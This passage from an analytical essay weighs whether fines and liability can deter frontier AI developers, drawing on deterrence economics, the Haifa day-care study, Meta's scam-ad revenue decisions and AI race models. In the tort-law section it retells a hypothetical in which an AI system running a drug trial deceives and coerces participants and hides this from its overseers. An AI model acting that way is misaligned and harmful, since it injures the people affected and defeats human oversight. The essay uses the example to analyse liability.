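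That calculation assumes that the chance of punishment stays at 25 percent whatever the firm does. Suppose the change also makes the firm look more careful and cuts the chance to 15 percent. With damages multiplied by four, the firm's expected damages fall from $60,000 to $30,000, so it would spend up to $30,000 on a change that reduces expected harm by only $10,000. The right multiplier would be one and a third.

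Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, show that a vague standard can lead companies to take too little care, because they might escape punishment, or too much, because extra care improves their chance of escaping it. In some cases the best multiplier is less than one.

An overcautious developer might hold back a useful model long after further testing had stopped reducing the risk, and much of the harm would fall on its users. Penalties can also harm users in other ways. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* finds that, in its model, penalties harm users even when they prevent copying. Of the laws now in force, the EU's is the most likely to cause excessive caution, because its duty to mitigate systemic risk is broad and its fines are large.

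The most direct remedy is a clearer standard, such as a list of tests that developers must complete before release. Companies might welcome one, since legal uncertainty hurts firms when regulators are more likely to pursue larger deviations from the law, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017). But such a list could quickly go out of date.

Graduated penalties can also help. Calfee and Craswell analyse a penalty that starts near zero for a slight breach and rises with the additional harm. A company close to the legal standard then has little to fear from a court's mistake, so it has no reason to be overcautious, and the simple 1/p multiplier becomes correct again. Graduated penalties also give a company that breaks the rules a reason to limit the damage. With a flat fine, a developer that has already skipped one required test has no reason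 to run the others. But this depends on telling slight breaches from serious ones, which is difficult if one missed test could lead to a catastrophe.

### Evidence that would refute the view

This view predicts that companies will reoffend after small or unlikely fines, so such cases do not count against it. Refuting it would require an industry in which violations did not fall after the expected penalty rose above what companies stood to gain. Researchers would have to estimate the gain and the probability of a fine before they knew the outcome. Otherwise, supporters could explain any failure by saying that the fine should have been larger.

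The view would also be weaker if large fines changed conduct only when regulators punished individuals as well, or if executives' pay and careers hardly suffered after their companies paid. Either finding would suggest that fines don't put pressure on the people who make the decisions. And if higher fines delayed safe models about as much as unsafe ones, companies would be responding to fines, but legislators would have much less reason to raise them.

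## The case that companies treat fines as a price

In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), Robert Cooter defined a price as money charged for doing something permitted, and a sanction as a penalty for doing something forbidden. According to the research summaries in the Cato Institute's *Planning Their Way to Poverty*, Cooter advised officials to use prices to make people take account of the harm they do to others, and sanctions to deter people from doing wrong. Critics of fines argue that companies can treat a payment as a price even when the law calls it a sanction.

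Suppose a law requires 12 weeks of testing before a model's release. If it charged $10 million for each week skipped, a developer would skip a week only if doing so was worth more than $10 million to it. If the charge rose to $11 million, some developers would test a little longer, so conduct changes gradually with the price. Suppose instead that any shortfall brought an expected penalty of $1 billion. Almost every developer would test for the full 12 weeks, and raising the penalty to $1.1 billion would change little, because few developers were close to breaking the rule. But if the law required 14 weeks, nearly all would test for two more weeks.

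The sharp response occurs only if the penalty is larger than the gain. If the expected penalty is $5 million and skipping the 12 weeks of testing is worth $200 million, the developer skips all of it and pays the penalty as a flat fee. A charge of $10 million per skipped week would give it a reason to do some testing.

Cooter also observed that a price usually depends on the harm done, not the actor's state of mind, while a sanction is usually harsher for deliberate wrongdoing. By that test, the EU's fine is closer to a sanction, because the Commission must find intent or negligence to impose it. California's fine for breaching a framework depends on severity alone, so it looks more like a price, and a low one. In the earlier example, skipping three months of safety work caused $50 million of expected harm, 50 times California's maximum fine.

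Cooter recommended sanctions where officials know what conduct is right but cannot measure the harm, and prices where they can measure the harm but do not know what conduct is right. Harm from frontier AI is very hard to measure, which favours sanctions. But officials then have to decide what conduct to require, and the state laws leave most of that decision to the developers.

### The day-care experiment

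A small fine may even increase the conduct it punishes. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied late pick-ups at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to wait with any child whose parents were late.

For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late pickups. Six randomly chosen centres then announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child collected ten or more minutes late, while the other four made no change. The fine was small compared with the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels, and less than a babysitter earned in an hour. At the start of week 17, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation.

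| Period | Late pick-ups per week, average centre with the fine | Average centre without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| During the fine (weeks 5–16) | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After the fine (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the fine ended. The further rise in the last four weeks was too small to be statistically significant.

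Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations. In the first, parents do not know how the owner will react to lateness, and some owners might expel a child. An owner who introduces a small fine reveals that nothing worse is likely to happen. Parents still know this after the fine ends, so they keep arriving late.

The second explanation involves social norms. Parents had seen the teacher's wait as a kindness they should not abuse, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy. To explain why lateness stayed high after the fine was removed, the researchers had to add another norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity." They could not tell from their data which explanation was right. They also accepted that a large enough fine would reduce lateness.

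### Replications and relevance to companies

*Revenge of the Game Theorist* quotes the game theorist Ariel Rubinstein, who objected that nobody had checked the research assistants' records in the original study and that the teachers were off limits. In *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) repeated the experiment at ten centres and recorded each family's lateness. Lateness rose again, and this time the further increase after the fine ended was statistically significant. The families who had been late most often before the fine showed the largest increases. The second study supports the original result, but it is a brief draft by the same researchers.

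Online surveys based on the day-care scenario have not reproduced the effect. Respondents said a fine would make them late less often, and returned to their earlier answers once the fine was removed. But people may not predict their own behaviour accurately.

A laboratory experiment suggests that a fine's effect depends on who pays it and who receives the money. In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) paid people in advance for a task. Those who didn't do it kept the payment but left a partner with extra work. Requiring defaulters to compensate the partner did not change average performance, because cooperative people did less and self-interested people did more. When the money went to the experimenter instead, cooperative people complied more. Regulators' fines resemble this last version because they go to the state rather than to the people at risk,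 so companies may be less likely to treat them as a price.

There is also some evidence about organisations. *Does monetary punishment crowd out pro-social motivation?* (Holmås, Kjerstad and colleagues, 2008) studied two large Norwegian hospitals, one of which fined long-term care providers when patients stayed in hospital too long. These delays fell when boundary changes moved providers from the hospital that fined to the one that did not, and rose when providers moved the other way. The researchers think the fines displaced the providers' own motivation to take patients promptly.

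These findings are weak evidence that a fine would make a frontier developer *more* likely to break a safety rule. The parents felt an obligation that a fine could weaken, little money was at stake and the centres detected every late arrival. Guilt may never have restrained a board with $200 million at stake. But the board can treat a fine as a price without any change of attitude, because it only has to compare the expected penalty with the gain from breaking the rule.

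The explanation about information applies to companies more readily than the one about guilt. A developer that feared unknown consequences might be reassured to learn that the maximum fine is $1 million. However, SB 53 leaves other legal remedies in place, and a scandal could lead legislators to pass a harsher law, so the developer might still face worse than the fine.

### How a company prices in a fine

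Internal documents show that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and also develops AI models, compared fines with revenue. The Reuters reporters Horwitz and Tham write that Meta was certain it would be fined over scam advertisements and expected penalties of up to $1 billion. But the scam ads with the highest legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months, so $1 billion was about seven weeks' revenue from them. According to a document from November 2024, that revenue was almost certainly larger than the cost of any regulatory settlement.

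Fortune (2025) reported that Meta also capped the revenue it would give up by acting against suspicious advertisers at 0.15 percent of total revenue, about $135 million. Staff reportedly said no when asked whether Meta would penalise high-spending Chinese partners that ran scams, citing the effect on revenue. Lawfare interprets the documents as evidence that managers weighed income from scam ads against the cost of regulatory action.

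The documents do not show how much Meta gained from breaking rules, since revenue is not profit and scams may drive users away. Horwitz and Tham found plans to reduce scam revenue over time. According to the November 2024 document, Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulatory action was near. A company spokesman denied that this was Meta's policy, the Gulf Times reported.

If the document is accurate, it partly supports the case for larger fines, because a company that acts when regulators are about to intervene is responding to the threat of punishment. The critics' claim is then that companies do respond to the threat, but regulators seldom make it large or immediate enough.

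A company can also treat fines as a price even if no executive decides that breaking the law is worthwhile, because the usual ways of managing legal costs make fines easier to absorb.

A legal reserve can turn a fine into one more budgeted expense. Under US accounting rules, a company records an expected loss once it is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it. When the fine falls due, the loss is already in the accounts, so the payment need not reduce that quarter's profit. Companies can do this even for very large penalties. Meta recorded a reserve of undisclosed size for a $25 billion penalty in New Mexico, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows*. A reserve does not make the fine cheaper or show that the company planned the violation.

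When a company settles without admitting fault, the fine loses much of the condemnation that separates a sanction from a price. The company can describe the payment as the cost of ending a dispute, and people who sue it later cannot rely on an admission. A regulator with few lawyers may still be better off with a quick settlement than with years in court.

Where the law allows it, insurance lets a developer replace an uncertain fine with a regular premium. If a developer had a one-in-five chance of a $50 million fine, an insurer might cover it for somewhat more than $10 million. But California bars insurers from covering losses caused by a policyholder's own wilful acts, and insurers can refuse risky customers. Owens (2026) reports in *Rhode Island scam-ad suit adds to Meta's legal bill* that liability insurers have avoided involvement in Meta's lawsuits. An insurer that offered cover might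 demand better safety practices, which could restore some of the lost deterrence.

Tax rules can reduce the cost of a settlement. US companies generally cannot deduct government fines from their taxable income, but they can deduct some payments for restitution or for coming into compliance if the settlement identifies them as such. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21 percent, a deductible payment of $100 million costs a profitable company $79 million. The company therefore has a reason to negotiate how the settlement labels the money as well as the total.

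A fixed maximum fine lets a company calculate the worst case before it acts. Without a low maximum, the company can badly underestimate the penalty. Owens reported that the price of insuring Meta's debt against default reached a record the day after the New Mexico penalty, so investors evidently did not see the penalty as a routine expense.

The scam ads may also cost Meta more than it expected. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's handling of them broke EU law, which could bring a fine of up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover, according to Smalley's *European Commission* (2026). Meta's limit of 0.15 percent of revenue, or $135 million, implies revenue of $90 billion. A fine of 6 percent of even that amount would be $5.4 billion. The Commission called on Meta to overhaul its approach, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul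 how it handles scam ads* (2026), but has not yet imposed a fine.

### Paying $1 million and carrying on

Some people discussing SB 53 publicly have asked whether a developer could keep ignoring the law and pay $1 million each time California caught it. Paying would not make the conduct lawful, and the Attorney General could sue again over a new violation. But SB 53 does not raise the maximum fine for repeat offenders, so a developer could keep paying no more than $1 million per violation.

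A $1 million fine is half a percent of the $200 million gain in the running example, even if the developer is certain to pay it. California would need to prove more than 200 separate violations to take away the gain, or more than 1,000 if the developer had a one-in-five chance of paying for each.

Even if a court counted each day of the three-month breach separately, the $92 million maximum would be less than half the gain. Three breaches over the same period could cost $276 million, which would deter a developer that was nearly certain to be caught.

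The critics' argument is far weaker against the EU's fines than against those in the American state laws. A developer can calculate the EU's turnover-based maximum too, but for a large company it is much higher.

### What could stop a company from paying and carrying on

Supporters of fines point out that penalties can escalate. New York and Illinois will triple the maximum fine to $3 million after a first violation, but either state would have to impose the maximum 68 times before the total exceeded a $200 million gain. Legislators could raise the maximum much further. A developer that openly treated the fine as a fee would give them a good reason to do so, but they might act only after several dangerous releases.

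Court orders are harder than fines to treat as a price, because a company cannot lawfully pay instead of complying. SB 53's penalty section does not provide for court orders, but California's unfair competition law lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop unlawful business practices, and a breach of SB 53 might qualify. If a judge ordered a developer to finish a required test before offering its model again, the developer would be in contempt of court if it disobeyed. However, the order might come too late to undo the head start the developer gained by releasing the model early.

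A developer found to have broken a safety law could also lose contracts, and researchers could become less willing to work there. These losses have no statutory maximum, so they are harder to budget for than a fine. They are probably smaller when the company settles without admitting fault, because customers and recruits then see only an allegation.

Some companies also obey the law without calculating whether it pays. Cooter (2000), in *Three Effects of Social Norms on Law*, distinguishes deterrence from internalisation, in which people come to accept an obligation as their own. Even in the Haifa experiment, parents were late for only about one pick-up in 20 before the fine. While the fine was in force, they were still on time for about nine pick-ups in ten, though being late cost only $2.70.

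A developer's engineers and lawyers might likewise insist on a test simply because the law requires it. A clear rule would then matter more than the size of the fine, and even California's law could change what they do. But competition may weaken this habit. If one developer skips the test, releases in March and pays the fine, a rival that obeys the law and waits until June loses customers, and its board may also start weighing the fine against lost sales.

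## The case that fines cannot control catastrophic risk or a race

Higher fines and better detection would address much of the complaint that companies treat fines as a price, but some critics argue that no fine could control certain decisions. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so a fine gives it little extra reason to avoid a catastrophe that would bankrupt it anyway. A developer that expects to lose its market by waiting may also accept almost any later penalty to release first.

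### Harm greater than the company's worth

A company is judgment-proof if it could not pay in full for the harm it might cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that such a company takes care as if the harm were only as large as its assets. Someone who owns $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000, because either would take everything they own.

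Let x be the cost of the care a company takes, q(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, h the harm an accident would do, and A the company's worth. The best level of care for society minimises

x + q(x)h.

A company that must pay for the harm it causes, but can pay no more than A, minimises

x + q(x)·min(A, h).

When h is greater than A, the company chooses the level of care that would be right for an accident costing A.

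Suppose that skipping the last three months of safety work adds a one-in-1,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $1 billion, which is more than the $200 million head start is worth, so the company ought to wait until June. But if the company is worth $100 billion, a fine can take no more than that, and the expected fine is only $100 million. The company would gain $100 million on average by releasing in March. Raising the penalty to $10 trillion would not change this, because the company still could not pay more than it is worth. It would wait only if it were worth more than $200 billion.

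The company also has no financial reason to make a catastrophe smaller. A safeguard that reduced the harm from $1 trillion to $200 billion would be worth nothing to it, since it would go bankrupt either way. The law professor Gabriel Weil makes this point in Noema.

A developer would never pay a fine for a catastrophe that killed everyone or destroyed the courts, whatever the statute said. Public money would not help either, because, as *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) points out, governments are also judgment-proof against existential risks. Fear for their own lives might restrain executives, but a fine would add nothing to that motive.

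This argument is strongest against penalties that apply only if harm occurs. The AI safety laws described earlier instead punish the breach of a duty, whether or not anyone gets hurt. With a one-in-five chance of a fine, a fine slightly above $1 billion is enough to make the company in the example wait. A company worth $100 billion could pay that, or the optimal penalty of $5 billion. But if the chance of a fine were one in 1,000, the break-even fine would be $200 billion, twice what the company owns. Limited wealth therefore matters for these fines mainly when violations are hard to detect or the developer is small.

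Shavell also found that the problem is milder when a company owes nothing if it took proper care. Suppose the chance of the catastrophe is three in 1,000 without the last three months of work and two in 1,000 with it. If the company is liable either way, the work cuts its expected loss from $300 million to $200 million, and that $100 million saving is less than the $200 million head start it would give up. If the company is liable only when it skipped the work, doing the work cuts its expected loss from $300 million to zero, which is enough to justify the delay. But this rule requires someone other than the developer to define proper care.

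### Charging for near misses

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil proposes collecting damages earlier, after accidents small enough for the company to pay for. If an AI system did limited harm in a way that suggested it could easily have caused a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages for the catastrophic risk.

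Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this from its human overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation totals $10 million. The court also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. That is an expected harm of $2 billion, which is divided among the participants, so each receives another $20 million.

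A developer worth $100 billion can pay a $2 billion damages award. If it expects courts to make such awards, it has a financial reason to reduce the risk of a catastrophe whose damages it could never pay. Damages go to the victims, so they are not fines, but a legislature could design a fine on the same principle, based on the risk that a safety incident had revealed. However, developers would then have more reason to hide incidents.

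The necessary award also depends on how often risky deployments lead to a near miss. If only one in ten did, and the court charged $2 billion for each near miss, developers would pay an average of $200 million per risky deployment, although each created $2 billion of expected harm. The award would have to be $20 billion for the average payment to equal the expected harm. With a large enough risk, the award would again exceed the company's worth, and the company could not pay it in full.

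Courts would have to change how they award punitive damages. They usually require malice or recklessness, which victims could rarely prove in AI cases. They are also reluctant to let punitive damages greatly exceed compensation, and in Weil's example they are 200 times as large. Weil argues that state courts have the power to make these changes, but prefers legislation, because developers need to know the rules before they decide what to release.

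A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen. If it put that chance at 0.02 percent instead of 0.2 percent, the punitive award would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil replies that any policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, if only implicitly. A jury would at least know how the system had failed, unlike a regulator approving it beforehand.

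The proposal works poorly if a catastrophe is likely to happen without smaller accidents first. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* similarly objects that harms correlated with uninsurable risks may be difficult to find. Developers might also prevent the small accidents without preventing the large one. For example, a company could train a system not to deceive patients in clinical trials but leave it just as likely to deceive people when more is at stake. Weil acknowledges this danger and would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways to prevent the smaller harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk. Courts would then have another difficult estimate to make.

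### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can make a company pay for a risk before anything goes wrong. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, the person expects to pay $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000, which is closer to the $10,000 of expected harm. The law has to require the cover because much of the premium pays for losses the person would otherwise escape.

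If the insurer can observe how much care a company takes, it can charge careful companies less. In the trillion-dollar example, full cover would cost $1 billion more for a March release than for a June one, so the company would wait. If the insurer cannot observe care, the premium is the same either way, and a fully insured company has even less reason to be careful than an uninsured one.

Private insurers probably could not cover a $1 trillion loss. Under the US scheme for nuclear accidents, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government covers the rest. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a comparable structure for AI. With the same limits, the government would bear almost 99 percent of the cost of a $1 trillion catastrophe. Weil opposes copying the nuclear scheme, arguing that developers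 should bear the risk of the worst outcomes themselves because nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) recommends requiring developers to insure against catastrophes but not routine risks. Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, would encourage developers to form a specialised insurer, ideally one they owned jointly. A developer could not use an insurer that it owned alone, because it would still bear the risk itself.

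### When waiting means losing the market

A company would not pay for the pressure it put on its rivals, even if it could pay for all the harm it caused. In Weil's example, Meta openly releases a model that helps Chinese developers catch up, and OpenAI then rushes out a system that causes harm. No court would plausibly hold Meta liable for that harm.

Pressure to release before rivals can also make a developer willing to risk a very large fine. Suppose a developer would be worth $100 billion if it released in March, but only $10 billion if it waited until June and a rival took the market. If releasing early carries a one-in-five chance of a fine that takes everything it owns, it would still be worth $80 billion on average, eight times what it would be worth if it waited.

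In general, let V be the developer's worth if it releases early and L its worth if it waits. The harshest possible fine takes all of V, so releasing early is worth at least (1 − p)V on average. A fine can deter only if

p > 1 − L/V.

In this example, the chance of being fined would have to exceed 90 percent to deter the developer. If waiting would leave the developer with nothing, no fine could deter it unless the fine was certain.

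The argument is much weaker when coming second costs little. If waiting would leave the developer with $99.8 billion, releasing early gains it only $200 million, and the $1 billion fine is enough to deter it. But the developer decides based on what it believes it would lose, and it may overestimate that loss. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, note that belief in an AI race can lead companies to cut corners whether or not the race is real.

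### A model of the race

Han and colleagues model a race between two developers drawn from a larger population. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions, which cost 1 unit, or skips them. A safe developer moves at speed 1, and an unsafe one at a higher speed, s. The two share 4 units of income per round in proportion to their speeds, and the first to finish wins a prize of 10,000 units. A safe developer needs about 100 rounds to finish. If an unsafe developer wins, a disaster destroys all its gains with probability r.

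The table gives a developer's average payoff per round when skipping precautions makes it 1.5 times as fast and the risk of disaster is 60 percent.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Developer is unsafe | 61 | 31 |

Two developers get 51 units each if both take precautions and 31 each if both skip them. But each developer does better by skipping precautions whatever its rival does, because it gets 61 instead of 51 if the rival takes them, and 31 instead of almost nothing if the rival doesn't. Both therefore skip precautions, although both would be better off if neither did.

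The risk of disaster, r, determines whether this dilemma arises. If we ignore the small costs and incomes, two safe developers each get half the prize. Two unsafe developers finish s times as fast but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − r, so they do better than two safe ones if (1 − r)s exceeds 1. With s = 1.5, this happens when r is below 33 percent.

In the model, developers tend to copy whichever strategy pays better. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and, on average, half of it against an unsafe one. A safe developer wins half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. If safe and unsafe rivals are equally common, the unsafe strategy pays better when 3(1 − r)s is greater than 1. With s = 1.5, that means a risk below 78 percent. When the risk is between 33 and 78 percent, developers would be better off if all of them were safe,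 but they learn to be unsafe.

Han and colleagues then add a developer that always takes precautions and punishes rivals that do not. After seeing a rival act unsafely, it slows the rival down, for instance by reporting it to the authorities, and loses some speed itself. This reduces unsafe behaviour in the dilemma range, especially when punishment slows the rival a lot and the punisher only a little. Punishment that slows the punisher a lot can still work if it slows the rival enough. If it stops both developers completely, safe developers that punish have the advantage throughout the range.

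When the risk is below 33 percent, strong punishment that burdens the punisher little still makes developers act more safely, although they would collectively gain more by taking the risk. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. Rewards that speed up safe developers avoid it, but in the dilemma range they usually reduce unsafe behaviour less than punishment does.

These sanctions reduce speed, so they resemble stop orders more than fines. Han and colleagues also considered a penalty closer to a fine, in which a developer caught acting unsafely loses its income for that round. Their results did not change, and they concluded that speed is what matters in a short race. But a round's income is at most 4 units, while the prize is worth 100 units per round to a safe winner. The finding therefore shows that a small fine fails, but not whether a fine proportionate to the prize would. The table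 implies that an expected fine of just over 10 units per round would make safety the better choice against a safe rival, and just over 30 would do so against an unsafe one.

Sanctioning only developers that break a safety pledge can reduce over-regulation. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) presents a later version of the model in which developers can pledge to take precautions. Those that break a pledge face sanctions from a rival or an institution, while those that never pledge are free to take risks. Many of the developers willing to pledge take precautions only if their rival has pledged too, so a rival gains no speed advantage over them by refusing. Low-risk races stay fast, and unsafe behaviour in the dilemma range falls. The state laws' fines for breaking a framework work similarly, except that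 a pledge in the model always promises full safety.

### Detection rates and penalties

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) add regulators to the race in *Both Eyes Open*. They study a regulatory market, in which the government sets safety targets and every AI company must hire a private regulator to check that it meets them. Some regulators invest in good detection methods, and the rest catch nobody. In the main version of their model, an unsafe developer that gets caught must slow to half the speed of a safe one.

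A detection rate of about 60 percent brought developers' behaviour closest to what was best for them collectively. Lower rates left more unsafe behaviour in the dilemma range, and higher rates deterred risks that were worth taking. Like Becker, Bova and colleagues found that the penalty has to be harsher when detection is less likely. But they doubt that regulators could use the harshest penalty, a complete ban from AI development, because it is very difficult to bar a powerful company from a market where it is established.

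How the government pays regulators also matters. In the model, paying them a bounty for each unsafe developer they catch fails. Developers behave safely when they see that a regulator has invested in detection, so the regulator earns no bounties and stops investing, and the developers become unsafe again. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators by default and taking the money back if they miss a violation.

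These models show how a race could make a weak sanction ineffective, but they do not measure the pressure on real developers. The researchers chose the prize, the speed advantage and the risk of disaster, so the 60 percent detection rate is not an estimate of what California or the EU needs. The simulated developers are equally capable, and each is either completely safe or completely unsafe. They learn by imitation in populations of 50 or 100, while the real frontier has a few large companies that can plan ahead, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge.

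The models' definition of over-regulation is also narrow. In the basic versions, the winning developer loses its gains in a disaster and nobody else is harmed, so a 30 percent chance of disaster can count as worth taking. When Bova and colleagues added large harms to the public, regulation became much more valuable and over-regulation mattered less. For the catastrophes that concern legislators, the acceptable risk would be far below 33 percent.

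### Fining every rival

Supporters of fines can reply that developers feel pressure to hurry because they fear their rivals will not wait. If every developer faces the same large and likely fine, each can expect the others to comply, so waiting no longer means losing the market. In the table, an expected fine of just over 10 units per round is enough when a developer trusts its rival to be safe, about a third of the amount needed when the rival is unsafe. A developer that already wanted to wait might welcome such a law, because it could tell investors that competitors had to wait too.

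A fine of 10 to 30 units can keep a safe industry safe, but it may not stop a race that has already begun. For that, developers would have to believe that their rivals were about to stop racing too. Regulators could encourage this belief by announcing the fine well before it applies and visibly enforcing it against the first company to break the rule.

This reply depends on the law reaching every serious rival. Bova and colleagues assume that regulation affects all companies equally, and acknowledge that this fails if countries have different rules. They expect large economies to avoid enforcing commitments that would put them at a disadvantage. California and the EU can fine a foreign developer that offers its models there, but may struggle to collect if the developer has no assets within their reach. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, particularly the United States and China,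 would enforce each other's liability judgments, but doubts that it is feasible.

If a rival is beyond the law's reach and skips precautions, regulators need a larger fine to make the domestic developer wait. Even if that fine works, the unsafe rival may win the race, and the risk of disaster may be no lower than before. This matters less when the domestic developer has a large lead. A company a year ahead of every rival beyond the law's reach could spend three more months on safety and still release first.

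Some domestic rivals also escape the fines, such as developers with too little revenue for SB 53's penalties to apply. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that governments can observe frontier companies fairly easily because there are so few, but that the ability to develop AI spreads quickly to smaller groups that governments can hardly see. A larger developer might not fear losing its whole market to a smaller rival, but it could still use that rival's freedom from fines as a reason not to delay deployment.

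## Do companies reoffend after fines and deferred prosecution?

If fines deter, a company that has paid one should be less likely to break the law again. Safety fines for frontier developers are too new to test this, so the evidence comes from other industries. Most of it concerns American companies that faced federal criminal charges. Nearly all of them settled by pleading guilty or signing a deferred or non-prosecution agreement, and usually paid a fine either way.

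### Misconduct while fines were rising

For most of the two decades before 2018, US prosecutors obtained larger fines from fewer companies. Corporate prosecutions fell by 29 percent between 2004 and 2014, and in 2018 courts convicted only 99 companies, the lowest number recorded up to then. Lund and Sarin (2021), in *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, tried to find out what happened to misconduct in these years. The government does not measure corporate crime as it measures burglary, so they used three substitutes:

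- Suspicious activity reports, which banks must file when they suspect financial crime. Reports that named the institution's own insiders rose between 2012 and 2019.
- Complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates consumer lending. From late 2014 to mid-2019 they rose for every type of product except mortgages.
- Whistleblowers' tips to the SEC, which rose in nearly every year from 2011 to 2018.

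Bank reports, consumer complaints and whistleblower tips could all have risen without any increase in crime. Banks may report more when regulators are watching them, and consumers took time to learn that the bureau's complaints service existed. Whistleblowers can earn 10 to 30 percent of what the SEC recovers in a large case, and lawyers had begun to advertise these rewards.

Lund and Sarin accept that better reporting probably explains part of the increase, but doubt that it explains all of it. Mortgage complaints fell after mid-2016, though they should have risen too if consumers had simply been learning to complain. Complaints also jumped as soon as the bureau widened its student-loan form in February 2016, which suggests that people learn about such changes quickly. These arguments are reasonable, but we cannot use them to estimate how much of the increase reflected more crime.

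Even if misconduct really did rise, that would not show that large fines fail to deter, because the chance of being fined may have fallen. If the fine, F, doubles while the probability of paying it, p, falls by two-thirds, the expected penalty falls by a third. Prosecutors were bringing fewer cases and seldom charged individuals, so under the simple model, crime could rise despite the record fines. The three measures also cover mainly financial misconduct, and penalties may affect it differently from decisions about product safety.

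### Counting repeat offenders

Lund and Sarin also looked for companies that had faced prosecution more than once. They started with 384 federal prosecutions of publicly traded companies between 2001 and 2018. After removing companies they could not match to financial data and merging cases about the same misconduct, they had 348 cases against 272 parent companies. Fifty-one of those companies (19 percent) were repeat offenders.

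| | One-time offenders | Repeat offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | 221 | 51 |
| Average penalty | $122 million | $256 million |
| Penalty as a share of assets | 16.84% | 0.22% |
| Penalty as a share of revenue | 19.28% | 0.55% |
| Penalty as a share of stock market value | 19.67% | 0.42% |

The repeat offenders paid about twice as much in dollars but far less relative to their size. Their later penalties were also larger than their first in dollars but smaller as a share of assets or revenue. Lund and Sarin suggest that such fines are too small to deter the largest companies.

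A few small companies with fines close to their total assets would greatly raise the average percentage for one-time offenders. More importantly, a fine deters if it is large compared with the gain from the violation, not with the company's size. Suppose a bank with $500 billion in assets earns $50 million from a fraud that is certain to be discovered. A $256 million fine would make the fraud clearly unprofitable, although it is only 0.05 percent of the bank's assets. Lund and Sarin reply that larger companies can usually do more harm, so their fines should be larger too. This is plausible on average, but they did not measure the harm or the gain in each case.

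Lund and Sarin also found that reoffending had increased, with repeat offenders accounting for 7 percent of the cases in 2010, 28 percent in 2011 and 50 percent in 2015. Some increase was inevitable because the records begin in 2001, so a company facing charges in 2002 had only one year of earlier records, while one facing charges in 2015 had fourteen. Lund and Sarin acknowledge this problem for the early years but think the jump after 2010 was too sudden for the start date to explain. A few banks probably contributed a lot to the 2015 peak, since Barclays, JPMorgan, the Royal Bank of Scotland and UBS all settled new cases that year.

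Public Citizen counted only companies that had already received a deferred or non-prosecution agreement. By September 2019 the Justice Department had made 535 such agreements, and it had later brought new criminal cases against 38 of the companies involved. Of these companies, 24 received at least one further agreement and 25 pleaded guilty to a later charge; some did both. All but two had appeared on the Forbes list of the world's 2,000 largest public companies, and half were banks or other financial firms.

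Public Citizen also found that the department punished companies for breaking their agreements only seven times, or in about 1 percent of agreements, and in four of those cases it merely extended the agreement. Yet 12 of the 38 companies faced a new federal criminal case before an earlier agreement had expired. If companies know that prosecutors seldom revive the original charges, the threat of revival adds little to the penalty they expect for reoffending.

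The Justice Department's own figure is similar. In a 2022 speech, *Deputy Attorney General Lisa O. Monaco Delivers Remarks on Corporate Criminal Enforcement*, Monaco, then the department's second-highest official, said that repeat offenders were involved in 10 to 20 percent of large corporate criminal settlements. She warned companies that they could no longer treat these settlements as "priced in", and said the department would be reluctant to give the same company one agreement after another.

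None of these figures measures how likely a company is to reoffend after its first fine. Lund and Sarin's 19 percent is a share of companies, while Monaco's range is a share of settlements. Public Citizen says repeat offenders account for 15 percent of all agreements, but that 15 percent includes each company's first agreement, made before it had reoffended. The total of 535 agreements also includes 81 with Swiss banks under a single tax programme, which lowers the repeat offenders' share.

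### Why a count cannot show that punishment failed

To know whether a fine worked, we would have to know how often the company would have offended without it. A large company can reoffend often even if the fine greatly improved its behaviour.

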